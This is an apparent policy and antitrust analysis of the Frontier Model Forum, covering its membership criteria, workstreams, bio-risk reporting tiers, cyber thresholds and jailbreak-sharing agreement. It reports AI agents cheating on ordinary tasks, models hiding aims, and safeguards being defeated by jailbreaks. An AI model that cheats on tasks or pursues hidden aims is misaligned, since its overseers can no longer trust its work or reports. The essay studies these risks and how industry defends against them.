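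SpaceXAI's safety test results are worse than its paperwork. FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get a model to assist reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing, while Grok 4.5's safeguards were defeated for less than $300. The Forum could refuse SpaceXAI under a strict reading of "track record of safety", but it would then have to explain why Google is a member, since the safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were also defeated for less than $300.

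The start-up fails on ability, however careful it is, because it lacks the resources to develop a frontier model and a few hundred customers is not deployment at scale. If each member pays about $500,000 a year, as the Forum's accounts suggest, three years of membership would cost the start-up about $1.5 million.

None of this shows that the Forum has rejected an applicant. It publishes an e-mail address for enquiries but no list of applications or refusals. SpaceXAI may never have asked to join. Musk has fought OpenAI in court and may not want to fund a body with OpenAI on its board. The absence of Chinese, European and smaller American developers could also be due to failed applications, a lack of interest or legal advice.

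### When exclusion breaks antitrust law

An association may normally choose its members. Its choice becomes an antitrust matter when the members compete with the applicant and control something the applicant needs. The first condition nearly always holds for the Forum, because a company that can develop or deploy frontier models at scale is almost certain to compete with at least one existing member.

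The leading case on membership rules is *Associated Press et al. v. United States* (1945). The Associated Press (AP) was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that gathered news and shared it among themselves. Its by-laws forbade members to supply news to outsiders. The restriction covered 1,179 of the 1,803 English-language dailies in the United States and about 83% of total circulation.

If a newspaper competed with no existing member, AP's board could elect it without any payment. Under AP's original rules in Illinois, a member had an absolute veto over the admission of a competitor. After the Illinois Supreme Court found AP to be in restraint of trade, the cooperative reorganised in New York and replaced the veto with a "right of protest", which only four-fifths of all members could overrule.

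AP softened the rule again in 1942, during a Department of Justice investigation. If the competing member objected, the applicant now needed a majority vote and had to pay 10% of everything AP had collected from the applicant's competitors in that field since 1900. For a new morning paper in New York, this came to $1,432,142.73, more than $25 million in today's money.

The Supreme Court held that these by-laws violated the Sherman Act on their face, even though other agencies sold news and AP had no complete monopoly. But the Court did not hold that a members-only service is illegal in itself. The ban on supplying outsiders was a problem because members could also keep competitors out, and the trial court suspended the ban only until AP gave up that power. In its decree, which the Department of Justice has published, the trial court also condemned the members' power to consider how admission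 would affect an applicant's ability to compete with them.

Forty years later, in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery & Printing* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court made exclusion easier to defend. The case involved a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops in the Pacific Northwest. Non-members could buy at the same prices, but members shared the profits through a yearly rebate. In 1978 the members expelled Pacific without notice, a hearing or an explanation. Pacific argued that they were punishing it for also selling wholesale. The cooperative replied that Pacific had broken the by-laws by failing to report a change of ownership.

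The appeals court had held the expulsion illegal under the per se rule because Pacific had received no hearing. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that the legality of an expulsion under antitrust law doesn't depend on the procedure used. Cooperatives need reasonable rules to function, and a rule about disclosing ownership could help this cooperative judge whether its members would pay their bills. The per se rule would apply only if the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something essential for effective competition. Otherwise a court should use the rule of reason.

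Kjersti Flaa, an entertainment journalist, sued the Hollywood Foreign Press Association after it refused to admit her. She also lost, in the federal appeals court in San Francisco in 2022. In an extract that Go Syfert's *Associated Press v. United States* reproduces, the judges distinguished the AP case because AP was a large organisation that explicitly excluded competitors and forbade its members to deal with outsiders.

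If the Forum refused to admit SpaceXAI and SpaceXAI sued, it would have a decent argument that the Forum has market power, since the six members include most of its main American competitors. It would struggle to show that membership is essential, because it has built and sold Grok without it. That argument would get stronger as the Forum became more successful. For example, if the exchange of jailbreaks became so good that large customers refused to buy from developers outside the Forum, SpaceXAI would start to lose sales.

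Objective criteria would help the Forum in such a case, though no court requires them. Under the AP decree, members may not consider the competition an applicant would bring, and a published test that the applicant plainly failed is good evidence that they didn't consider it. Vague criteria offer less protection. If five members voted that SpaceXAI lacked a "track record of safety", SpaceXAI's lawyers would show the jury FAR.AI's results for Google.

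The criteria should also serve the association's work, as the ownership rule did in *Northwest*. The safety requirements do this quite well, because a member with poor internal controls might leak a working jailbreak, and the others would then stop sharing. The Forum could argue that careful selection makes the exchange possible and so benefits competition by giving customers more reliable products. The requirement to pay for three years also looks reasonable if every member pays on the same terms, whereas AP's entry payment applied only to applicants whose competitors objected.

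Access to the benefits matters at least as much. Anyone can read the Forum's issue briefs and technical reports. The Forum has also invited outside experts and organisations to comment on its jailbreak ratings until 21 December 2026, so SpaceXAI could use the scheme and even help to revise it. But outsiders are not part of the private exchange of information. Two unpublished terms would affect the legal risk. The first is whether members may still report their own findings to a non-member. If the 2025 agreement forbids that, it resembles AP's ban on supplying outsiders. The second is the voting rule for admissions, because giving each member a veto would bring back the arrangement that AP had to abandon in Illinois.

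### Large companies judging their competitors

On the day of the launch, Confino (2023) suggested in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* that the Forum might be the first true AI lobby. The Forum's policy against lobbying partly addresses that criticism, but its membership still looks like a club for the biggest companies. Every member is American, and four of the six are among the most valuable companies in the world.

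The usual reply is that only a few companies can train frontier models because training costs so much, and the Forum does not control the price of chips. Anthropic was only two years old when it helped to found the Forum, so a young company can qualify if it has enough money and talent. This argument justifies restricting a small private exchange, where each extra recipient is another possible leak, better than it justifies restricting the Forum's work on best practices. A start-up that adapts other companies' models has to work with whatever practices become standard, and it may know which of them only a company with a thousand-person safety staff could follow.

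The complaint that incumbents judge their rivals is harder to answer, because the founders wrote the criteria and no outsider seems to help apply them. Nothing public suggests that the members have abused their position, and they admitted Amazon and Meta, both serious competitors. Still, an independent panel could decide whether an applicant qualifies, and the board could keep control of the budget and the work. This would cost little and would also protect the members, because a rejected applicant would find it hard to show that its competitors had conspired to exclude it.

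The largest gap is the lack of a published rule for removing members. Neither the membership page nor the annual report explains how a member could be suspended or expelled, or provides for periodic checks that members still meet the criteria. The Forum may have such a rule in its unpublished by-laws. Under *Northwest*, even an expulsion without a hearing isn't automatically illegal, so the Forum has considerable legal freedom here. A rule would still be wise, because without one the other five members would have to improvise a response if a member stopped all its safety work. A punishment improvised by competitors looks much more like a boycott than one they announced in advance.

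### Whether the members still qualify

Members' models can fall behind the most capable ones. As of 6 December 2025, Meta's most recent large public models were the Llama 4 series from April. The best one then available, Maverick, scored 69.8% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o1-preview, on sale since September 2024, had scored 73.3%, so on that test Meta had no model that met the Forum's definition of a frontier model.

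Meta could still satisfy the criterion as written, because it clearly had the resources to build a frontier model. It has since tried to close the gap. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* that on 12 October 2026 the company launched a new family of models that it describes as competitive at the frontier.

The safety criteria produce closer cases. In February 2026 Anthropic, perhaps the member with the strongest reputation for caution, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause if its safeguards failed to keep up with its models' abilities. This was a real retreat, but it probably doesn't breach the Forum's criteria. They require a review process that may delay or suspend deployment, which is a low bar because a company can meet it without promising in advance to stop. Anthropic's restricted first release of Mythos is recent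 evidence that its reviews still affect what it sells.

Google's results show that a member can also meet the Forum's criteria in full while selling a model that is easier to misuse, or less honest, than a competitor's outside the Forum. The criteria cover processes and publications, and Google has plenty of both. Besides the FAR.AI test, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, compared with 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. Google's newer and larger Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0%, so the weak result doesn't apply to all of Google's models.

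Meta has the most to explain on outside evaluation. In June 2026 the White House was urging it to submit its models for voluntary government review (Hale, 2026, *We hope to sign the agreement soon*), as OpenAI, Google and others already did. Meta, a Forum member, was then outside the government's testing programme, even though SpaceXAI, a non-member, was taking part. The Forum doesn't specifically require government testing, and Meta could point to other outside evaluators or to a later agreement.

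Meta's hiring of safety staff also went badly. Late that month it hired a team from Virtue AI, a safety start-up that had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI, including the co-founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo. They were gone by early October, as Gold (2026) first reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*. A Meta spokesman blamed a clash of working styles and said that the company's superintelligence lab was still working on safety, alignment and risk management, according to 전 (2026) in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*. An association with a safety criterion should ask for an update after an event like this, although losing one team doesn't prove that a company has stopped supporting safety research.

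All six members probably still meet the criteria, mainly because a large enough company can meet them easily. The Forum could set a stricter test by requiring every member to meet the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which FAR.AI published along with its leaderboard, and having an outside laboratory check compliance each year. This test would be far more objective than a "track record of safety", and no member could call it technically impossible, because the standard consists entirely of defences that leading developers already use in their products. But Google might well have failed such a check in July 2026, and it has a seat on the board that would have to adopt the test.

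## Setting the agenda

An association of competitors can avoid much of its antitrust risk by keeping certain subjects off its agenda. The Forum's three mandates alone are too broad to exclude those subjects, because best practices for safety could include a rule on when to release a model. The Forum narrows the mandates through workstreams, which are groups of members' specialists and invited outsiders that each work on one type of risk or one part of risk management.

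In August 2024 the Frontier Model Forum had five workstreams: biology, cyberattacks, security, safety evaluations and safety frameworks. By 2026 it had added one on nuclear security, and its briefs on evaluations appeared under the frameworks workstream. This table groups the main publications by subject.

| Workstream | Question | Main publications |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Bio | Could a model help someone cause a biological disaster, and how can developers measure and limit that help? | Briefs on evaluations, reporting, thresholds and mitigations (2024–25) and on AI agents that use biological tools (2026) |
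| AI-Cyber | Could a model help someone carry out a destructive cyberattack, or do it alone? | Technical report (February 2026), jailbreak ratings (autumn 2026) |
| AI Security | How can developers protect their own models and systems? | Briefs on basic practices and cyber defence (2024), and on model copying and AI agents (2026) |
| Frontier AI Frameworks | How should a developer decide when a model needs stronger safeguards? | Five briefs on evaluations, thresholds and frameworks (2023–25), four technical reports (2025) |
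| AI-Nuclear | Could a model help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear plant? | Research update (January 2026) |

Members' employees do much of the work. The cyber group began with the people who lead evaluations and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how). Outsiders join through workshops and, in biology, through expert meetings every two months. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page mentions virology, microbiology, bioengineering and pandemic preparedness among the fields the workstream draws on. The Forum's *AI Security Workstream* page describes workshops that bring together cybersecurity professionals and AI researchers.

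Specialists often test models for dangerous abilities before release, so they know about products that competitors haven't seen. They can discuss testing methods at length without mentioning those products, but someone has to keep the conversation on methods.

The nuclear workstream shows how the Forum narrows a subject. In 2025 it held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Assessing whether AI helps with weapons design would have required classified information, so the participants concentrated on theft of nuclear material and sabotage of civilian plants. According to the Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, the experts thought AI was more likely to speed up existing threats than to create new ones. For example, it might infer a plant's layout from scattered public documents. They also thought an attacker's main obstacle was getting hold of the material,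 so strengthening the plants' defences may be more useful than restricting the models.

This is a convenient conclusion for AI companies. VCDNP (2025) went further and concluded that responsibility for reducing these risks will fall disproportionately on the nuclear security community. Its paper presents independent research, but the Forum funded the workshops behind it. The conclusion may well be right, since a thief needs more than knowledge to get past guards, but it would be more persuasive if someone else had funded the workshops.

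### What the agenda leaves out

The Forum deals with severe risks to public safety and security, so biased hiring software, copyright and job losses fall outside its work. It also concentrates on general-purpose models. When the US AI Safety Institute asked about models trained specifically on chemical and biological data, the Forum commented mainly on how those models interact with general-purpose ones (*FMF US AISI Chem Bio RFI Response*, 2024).

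These limits help legally, because people who meet to discuss how to test a model's knowledge of viruses have no reason to mention prices or customers. The publications are mostly about definitions and methods. Of the 18 issue briefs that the Frontier Model Forum had published by July 2026, eight have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in the title. This tentative wording is scientifically honest, because the field is young. It also makes it harder to argue that members have agreed to follow a brief, although a court would look at what they did as well as at the title.

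The workstream descriptions are less careful. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page lists "common approaches to capability and risk thresholds" as an aim. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page goes further and promises "standardized evaluation protocols and reporting requirements". An antitrust lawyer would probably want to remove "requirements", since the Forum has no announced power to impose any and is legally safer without that power.

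The most surprising omission is a workstream on models that act dangerously on their own. The Forum does address the subject elsewhere. One of its technical reports covers AI that could improve itself or conduct AI research autonomously, and a January 2026 brief is about monitoring models' written reasoning. One possible reason for the omission is that the subject is unusually commercially sensitive. To agree on when automated AI research becomes dangerous, members might have to tell each other how much of their own research they have automated, which is among the most valuable things a competitor could learn.

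### Who may see the results of a biological test

Developers test whether their models could help someone create a biological threat. Publishing the results lets outsiders check them, but it can also give attackers knowledge or ideas. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) therefore sorts information about these tests into three tiers.

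| Tier | Audience | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Research question, general method, participants' expertise, main findings, limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Full threat models, detailed methods and results, techniques for improving the model's performance |
| Private | The developer, plus evaluators or security agencies that need the information | Exploitable weaknesses, training data, private test sets |

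Suppose a company finds that novices who use its model complete twice as many steps of a laboratory procedure as novices who use a search engine. It could publish that it ran a controlled trial, along with the participants' training and the overall level of risk. It could give trusted experts the detailed results and its scoring method. If a prompt had got past the model's safeguards, the company would keep the prompt private until it had fixed the problem or a set period, such as 12 months, had passed.

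The tiers are recommendations, and a worrying result can move information to a more restricted one. The experts disagreed about which tier some information belonged in. Many wanted developers to publish the techniques they use to get the best performance from a model during a test, but there wasn't enough consensus, so the Forum put these in the more restricted middle tier.

Most of this information wouldn't help a competitor commercially, but the performance techniques might. They include fine-tuning (extra training for a task) and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a problem in steps), which also improve commercial products. The identity of the tested model can be just as sensitive. A company that gives competitors detailed results for an unreleased model reveals that the model exists, roughly how good it is, and perhaps that it is nearly ready. The brief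 has no rule for unreleased models. Waiting until after release would remove most of the antitrust risk, but the warning might come too late.

The Forum also mixes commercial reasons for secrecy with safety reasons. It allows developers to withhold test methods from the public because they are proprietary. It also suggests that developers could share proprietary test sets through trusted networks such as the Forum, so competitors might see tests that customers can't. There is a good technical reason to keep test sets private, since developers can train models on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and the scores then mean little.

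The brief is unlikely to align members' release decisions, because it sets no score at which a developer should hold a model back. But it could align what they tell customers. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld a ruling against dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers. The dentists argued that insurers might misread the X-rays and deny patients proper care, but the Court did not accept this as a reason to withhold information the insurers wanted. AI developers would have a better argument for withholding instructions that could help someone make a weapon, but a worse one for hiding which models have weak safeguards, which a hospital or bank would want to know before buying.

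The Forum gives inconsistent advice on whether to name the tested model. In one passage, it recommends naming the model if it is already public, even though this may increase the hazard, because outside experts can then help fix the problem. In another, it advises against naming a model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risks, and makes no exception for public models. Each company can resolve this conflict for itself while the tiers remain advice, but a mutual promise to stay silent would be much riskier.

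### Common thresholds for cyberattacks

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish a frontier AI framework, or risk policy, and 12 developers had done so by April 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also counted at least 12 that November.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the two stages that these frameworks typically share. The developer first tests whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training or release the model.

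The members' thresholds partly overlap. In biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports an emerging industry consensus on a core threshold. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) finds two common concerns about cyberattacks: that a model could enable people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and that it could carry out a whole attack without human help. This table summarizes the six members' thresholds as of January 2026, as set out in the 2026 report.

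| Company | What the model can do at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Materially help a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected corporate network automatically; find and exploit critical unknown flaws before defenders can fix them; cause widespread economic damage through scams |
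| Microsoft | Four levels, from gathering public information to helping experts attack hardened targets |
| OpenAI | Two levels, from removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks to attacking hardened systems without human help |

Competitors learn almost nothing new from this, because the companies had already published their frameworks. The thresholds also differ too much to produce a common release decision. Amazon's threshold assumes an attacker with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, while Microsoft's "high" level starts with less skilled attackers. Several thresholds depend on words such as "significant" or "material", which each developer interprets for itself.

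The members also don't measure the same things. The report lists nine public tests that members have cited, of which seven were cited by only one company and none by more than three. One of the two most widely cited is Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. By June 2026 it could no longer distinguish between the strongest models, because Anthropic's Mythos had completed every task, as Meserole told Congress. The Forum advises developers to combine different kinds of evidence, such as whether the model can find an unknown flaw, write complex malware or attack a hardened target by itself. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination proves that a model has crossed a threshold.

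The Forum would like more agreement on what counts as "significant" help. Suppose the members decided that a model gives significant help if novices who use it complete twice as many steps of an attack as novices who use a search engine. Anthropic could still restrict its model to selected customers if it met that definition, while Google could add filters to its own and sell it to everyone. A shared definition would let customers and governments compare the two models, which a court could count as a benefit to competition.

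If the members also agreed not to sell such a model without a particular set of safeguards, they would be limiting each other's products. Safeguards can make a model less useful, so a developer that blocks fewer legitimate requests can win customers. A court would have to weigh the loss of that competition against the benefits. If the members agreed to delay every such model by three months, they would be in almost the same position as the two labs that agreed to wait until June.

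The Forum has published nothing that goes this far. The cyber report doesn't prescribe a combination of safeguards, and the mitigation report describes what members do and adds that other approaches are equally valid. But some of the safeguards the mitigation report lists are also commercial decisions. "Access control" includes checking users' identities, giving some customers more capable versions and releasing a model in stages, so it determines who can buy a product and when. Members can safely describe how these methods work, but they should be much more careful about discussing which customers will get their next model, or when.

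Discussing tests can reveal the same information, because developers often repeat their cyber tests as close to release as possible. A member who mentions that the final round has started has effectively disclosed that a launch is near.

Looking for consensus also has a drawback for safety, because a report on what members already agree about can point out gaps but won't fill them. The cyber report, for example, notes that most frameworks concentrate on unskilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most harm.

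### Turning the Forum's work into a standard

The Forum has no authority over developers outside its membership, but it can contribute to standards that others adopt. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), it drew on its members' expertise and the consensus in its technical reports to advise NIST, the US standards agency, on a standard for testing AI. Outside researchers have also compared companies' safety frameworks with formal standards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) credits the frameworks with introducing concrete mechanisms such as capability thresholds and triggers for new evaluations.

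INCITS 594, a formal standard now under development, would create a framework for managing risks unique to frontier AI. INCITS is an American committee for information technology standards, accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites industry, government, academia and civil society to take part. It also quotes Meserole supporting the project and names him as moderator of a July session on it, with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. The Forum is a prominent supporter, but ANSI doesn't identify it as the project's sponsor or author.

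An ANSI-accredited body is a safer place than the Forum's board to write rules for the whole industry. ANSI requires the bodies it accredits to admit affected parties, balance their interests and hear appeals, so a start-up that the Forum would reject can still object to a rule that only the largest companies could follow. Open membership can still be abused, as it was when the conduit makers packed a fire-safety meeting with new members. Six companies that have already agreed on their definitions will also be better prepared than anyone else, but their opponents can at least read the draft and vote against it.

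### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's four founding companies set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 to support outside research. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations also contributed. The Forum's annual report gives the fund's size as $12 million, while its *AI Safety Fund* page gives it as "$10 million+".

The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI. The second round, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists their projects. Apollo Research is building monitors to detect AI agents that pursue hidden aims, and Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI. If the fund totals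 $12 million, the two rounds left at most about $2.8 million, before administrative costs. The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles to safety research.

Funding outside research carries less antitrust risk than exchanging members' own data because the companies give money to a third party and don't have to share information with each other. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, two of the fund's original rules reduced the risk further. Grants could pay only for research on already deployed models, so applicants did not need information about unreleased products. The fund would also make the results public, so customers and companies outside the Forum could use them. In practice, dangerous material is an exception. One recipient, Nemesys Insights, has written about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial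 threats, and their publication depends on a safety review.

Joint research can still harm competition if it replaces research that the companies would have done separately. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used a joint programme on pollution controls to avoid competing to develop and install such controls. The defendants settled that year without a trial. The AI Safety Fund would raise a similar problem if its contributors agreed to leave some kind of safety research to the fund. No public evidence suggests such an agreement, and the fund is tiny compared with the members' budgets.

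A bigger concern is who chooses the researchers. At first the Meridian Institute, a non-profit, administered the fund independently. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum began to manage the fund directly. Because the Forum's staff answer to the companies whose models the researchers test, the staff have an incentive to avoid projects that might embarrass a member.

The second round gives some reassurance. FAR.AI received a grant to study the gap between models' safeguards and the people trying to defeat them, and the following year it published the leaderboard on which Google's model did badly. The grant may not have paid for the leaderboard, and the Forum may not have expected the result. An outside panel to select projects would still cost little and would restore some of the independence that the fund lost with Meridian.

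## Writing the 2025 agreement

On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that all its member firms had signed an agreement to share information about risks from frontier models. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of preparation with the members' technical experts and lawyers, who had to define what competitors could tell each other and set up the necessary legal protections.

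The Forum also tried a more cautious kind of sharing before the announcement. It drew lessons from members' publications, including Anthropic's write-ups of several jailbreaks and OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, and helped notify researchers at the other companies. Lessons from a publication carry little antitrust risk because customers can read it too. Attackers can also read it, so a company needs a private channel if it wants to warn its competitors before attackers find out.

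Sharing under the agreement is voluntary and limited to members. No published term requires a company to report anything, so a member that withheld information about a dangerous flaw would apparently not be in breach. Members are probably most tempted to withhold information when the flaw is in their own next product.

In his June 2026 testimony, Meserole (2026) called the contract a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" to which all members are party. The term suggests that it is separate from the membership contract, and the Forum's membership criteria don't mention it, so in principle a company could join the Forum without signing the agreement, or sign it without joining. In its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum said it planned to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May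 it was still describing the exchange as a pilot among the six members.

### What members may share

The agreement limits both what members share and how recipients use it. The fullest public account is the Frontier Model Forum's issue brief of 12 May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Under the agreement, shared information must fall into at least one of three categories, which are vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The definitions have the same wording in the 2025 announcement, the brief and the Forum's standing page, *FMF Information Sharing*, so they may well follow the contract closely.

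The Forum also describes the covered information as "unique to frontier AI". A company would therefore normally report an ordinary web server bug through existing channels, such as the information sharing and analysis centres where firms in one industry warn each other about cyberattacks.

**Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses or exploitable flaws that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functionality. The Forum's examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (crafted to make a model malfunction), data poisoning (planting harmful material in training data) and other attempts to bypass safeguards. The Forum says members may share "information and artifacts", so a company can apparently send the jailbreak itself as well as a description.

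This category has the most obvious safety value, because the recipient can test its own model the same day. If the flaw is in a public model, a report need not reveal much about any company's business. A report on data poisoning is more commercially sensitive, because the company may have to name a dataset it bought or a website it collects from to explain where the harmful material came from, and competitors would like to know what it trains on.

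The phrase "intended functionality" is also broad. A coding model that often stops halfway through long tasks has a weakness that compromises its intended functionality, but that weakness has no bearing on public safety. The Forum presumably doesn't want such reports, since it says the sharing is meant to manage key risks to national security and public safety. But if the contract contains only the definition, a lawyer would want that purpose added.

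The **threats** covered are those "directed to the unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier AI models". Members may share information about potential attackers, their methods, and cyber-threat indicators, which are technical traces such as the internet addresses an attacker uses. By comparing these traces, members could expose an attacker who spreads an attack across several services.

Read strictly, this definition covers attacks on models better than attacks carried out with them. A criminal who pays for an account and gets a model to write ransomware hasn't necessarily gained unauthorised access. The case would fit if the criminal had to trick the model, because that is manipulation, and the trick itself would be a vulnerability. But the Forum was already using OpenAI's threat intelligence reports before the agreement, and those are largely about people misusing OpenAI's products,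 so members probably read the definition broadly.

The commercial risk comes from customer data. A list of suspicious accounts may include legitimate customers, and the volume of suspicious traffic can help a company estimate how much a competitor sells in a country. If several companies close the same customer's account after one of them circulates a name, the customer could allege a boycott, so there is also an antitrust risk. Each company should therefore check the evidence against its own records and decide for itself whether to close the account.

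**Capabilities of concern** are abilities of frontier models that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as those related to developing CBRN threats, offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy (acting without human direction). A warning about a new ability gives other developers time to test for it and prepare safeguards before their own models acquire it.

This category needs the most care because dangerous abilities are often close to the abilities that companies sell. Few customers choose a model for its knowledge of nerve agents, but a model that is good at breaking into computers is usually good at writing and repairing software, and many business customers want a model that can work alone for days. The opening sentence of the Frontier Model Forum's announcement refers to "capability advances", which would cover almost any improvement in a product. The later documents use the safer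 phrases "concerning capabilities" or "capabilities of concern".

Suppose a company's unreleased model completes 80% of the steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, while the best public model completes 50%. If the company tells its competitors, they learn that it has a model that is probably much better at software work than anything on sale and may be nearly ready for release. A competitor could then bring forward its own launch, or cancel a price cut on a model that will soon seem outdated.

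In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a legal paper on cooperation between AI developers, Felstead (2025) raises the same difficulty, that access to a non-public model may let a competitor infer market-sensitive information. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2026), in its response to the federal antitrust agencies, asks for legal protection for sharing information about AI misuse, but argues that exchanges about companies' future innovation plans should remain "highly suspect". A test score from an unreleased model can contain both kinds of information.

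Several precautions would reduce the problem. The company could wait until the model is public. It could share the test without the score, so that other developers can run it on their own models. It could also remove its name, but this gives weak protection in a group of six, particularly if only two or three members could plausibly have built such a model. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided the problem in 2025 by running their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models. Felstead considers the restriction to public models a shortcoming because it rules out earlier warnings, but it was also a sensible antitrust precaution.

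The Forum hasn't explained whether its agreement covers unreleased models. A reasonable default would be to keep test results for those models out of the exchange. If an ability is so dangerous that competitors need a warning before release, the company's lawyers could clear a short message that describes the ability and the test without identifying the model or giving its score or release schedule. The company could send the full results to the government. Many developers already have separate voluntary channels with the government, according to Meserole.

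All three categories describe problems, not remedies. This is strange because a member told about a jailbreak would often want to know how the sender stopped it. The antitrust exemption that Congress passed in 2015 for sharing cybersecurity information covered both a "cyber threat indicator" and a "defensive measure". The Forum's members do seem to share remedies, since the February 2026 update lists "enhanced safety protocols" among the things they have exchanged. Either they treat a remedy as information that relates to a vulnerability, or the contract has a term that the summaries leave out.

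### What recipients may do with it

Recipients may use shared information only for certain purposes, and the Frontier Model Forum lists nine of them. The table's last column gives the wording that ties each use to safety.

| Covered use | What the recipient may do | Limiting words |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve systems for detecting threats; build profiles of attackers and lists of warning signs | "solely for safety and security purposes" |
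| Safe development of models | Inform development practices, for example by generating synthetic data for fine-tuning | "safety-specific"; "to address known safety gaps" |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats in advance | "limited to safety and security incidents" |
| Model evaluations | Inform automated tests and red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses) | "limited to identifying and mitigating safety- and security-relevant risks" |
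| Safeguards | Improve defences against known attacks, such as adversarial inputs or data poisoning | "for safety and security purposes only" |
| Safety research | Advance research that promotes responsible development and enables independent capability and safety evaluations | None beyond "AI safety research" |
| Safety guidance | Inform internal policies, governance frameworks and compliance procedures | "directly related to AI safety and security" |
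| Monitoring | Improve systems that detect odd behaviour, unauthorised access or potential misuse | "for safety and security purposes only" |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair weaknesses in the recipient's own systems | "limited to safety- and security-relevant assessments" |

Six of the nine descriptions are explicitly restricted by "solely", "only" or "limited to". The other three, safe development, safety research and safety guidance, rely on the word "safety" to limit their scope, and it is harder to decide what counts as safety research than what counts as a safeguard.

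Safe development needs the closest scrutiny because it lets a recipient train its model on material derived from a competitor's report. Suppose a company receives 500 jailbreaks about dangerous biology. It has a model write 20,000 similar requests, pairs each with an appropriate response, and fine-tunes its product on this synthetic data (training examples written by a model). If the product now refuses those requests, the company has closed a known safety gap, which is plainly a covered use.

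But synthetic data made to close a safety gap can also improve the product. The product may get better at distinguishing a terrorist's question from a vaccine researcher's and so refuse fewer legitimate requests, and a drug company might switch to it for that reason. The published wording doesn't settle whether this matters. The most sensible reading is that the company may keep an improvement it got while fixing the safety problem, but may not use a competitor's data in order to win the drug company's business.

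Other cases are clearer. If the 500 jailbreaks came with detailed scientific answers, and the company trained its model to give those answers to paying customers, it would be adding an ability, which the wording doesn't allow. The same limit applies to a report that explains how a competitor got the best performance from a model during a hacking test. The recipient may use the method to test its own model properly but may not build it into its commercial coding agent, even though the same engineers might work on both and would remember what they had read.

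This raises few antitrust concerns, because a better product benefits customers even if a competitor's data helped to improve it. The greater risk is that companies will stop sending reports if they suspect the reports are improving a competitor's sales. The Forum designed the agreement both to comply with antitrust law and to protect intellectual property, and the second aim probably explains the limits on use at least as much as the first.

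The list's most valuable feature for antitrust purposes is that none of its nine uses covers setting a price, choosing a launch date, planning a product or writing an advertisement. If a sales team learns from a shared report that a competitor's safeguards are weak, it is not allowed to tell a bank that is choosing between the two products. This leaves the bank without information that could affect its choice. The sales team's company can still test the competitor's public model independently and advertise what it finds, provided it doesn't use the shared report as a guide.

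Safety guidance is the use most likely to affect release dates. A company may use shared information to inform its internal policies, including its rules on when a model is too dangerous to release. Suppose two members hear about a new hacking ability in March, and in April each tightens its policy and postpones a model. Both would have acted within the agreement, and independent decisions are lawful. But a plaintiff would cite the March message as evidence that the decisions weren't independent. Each company should therefore record its own reasons when it makes the decision, and neither should tell the other what it plans to do.

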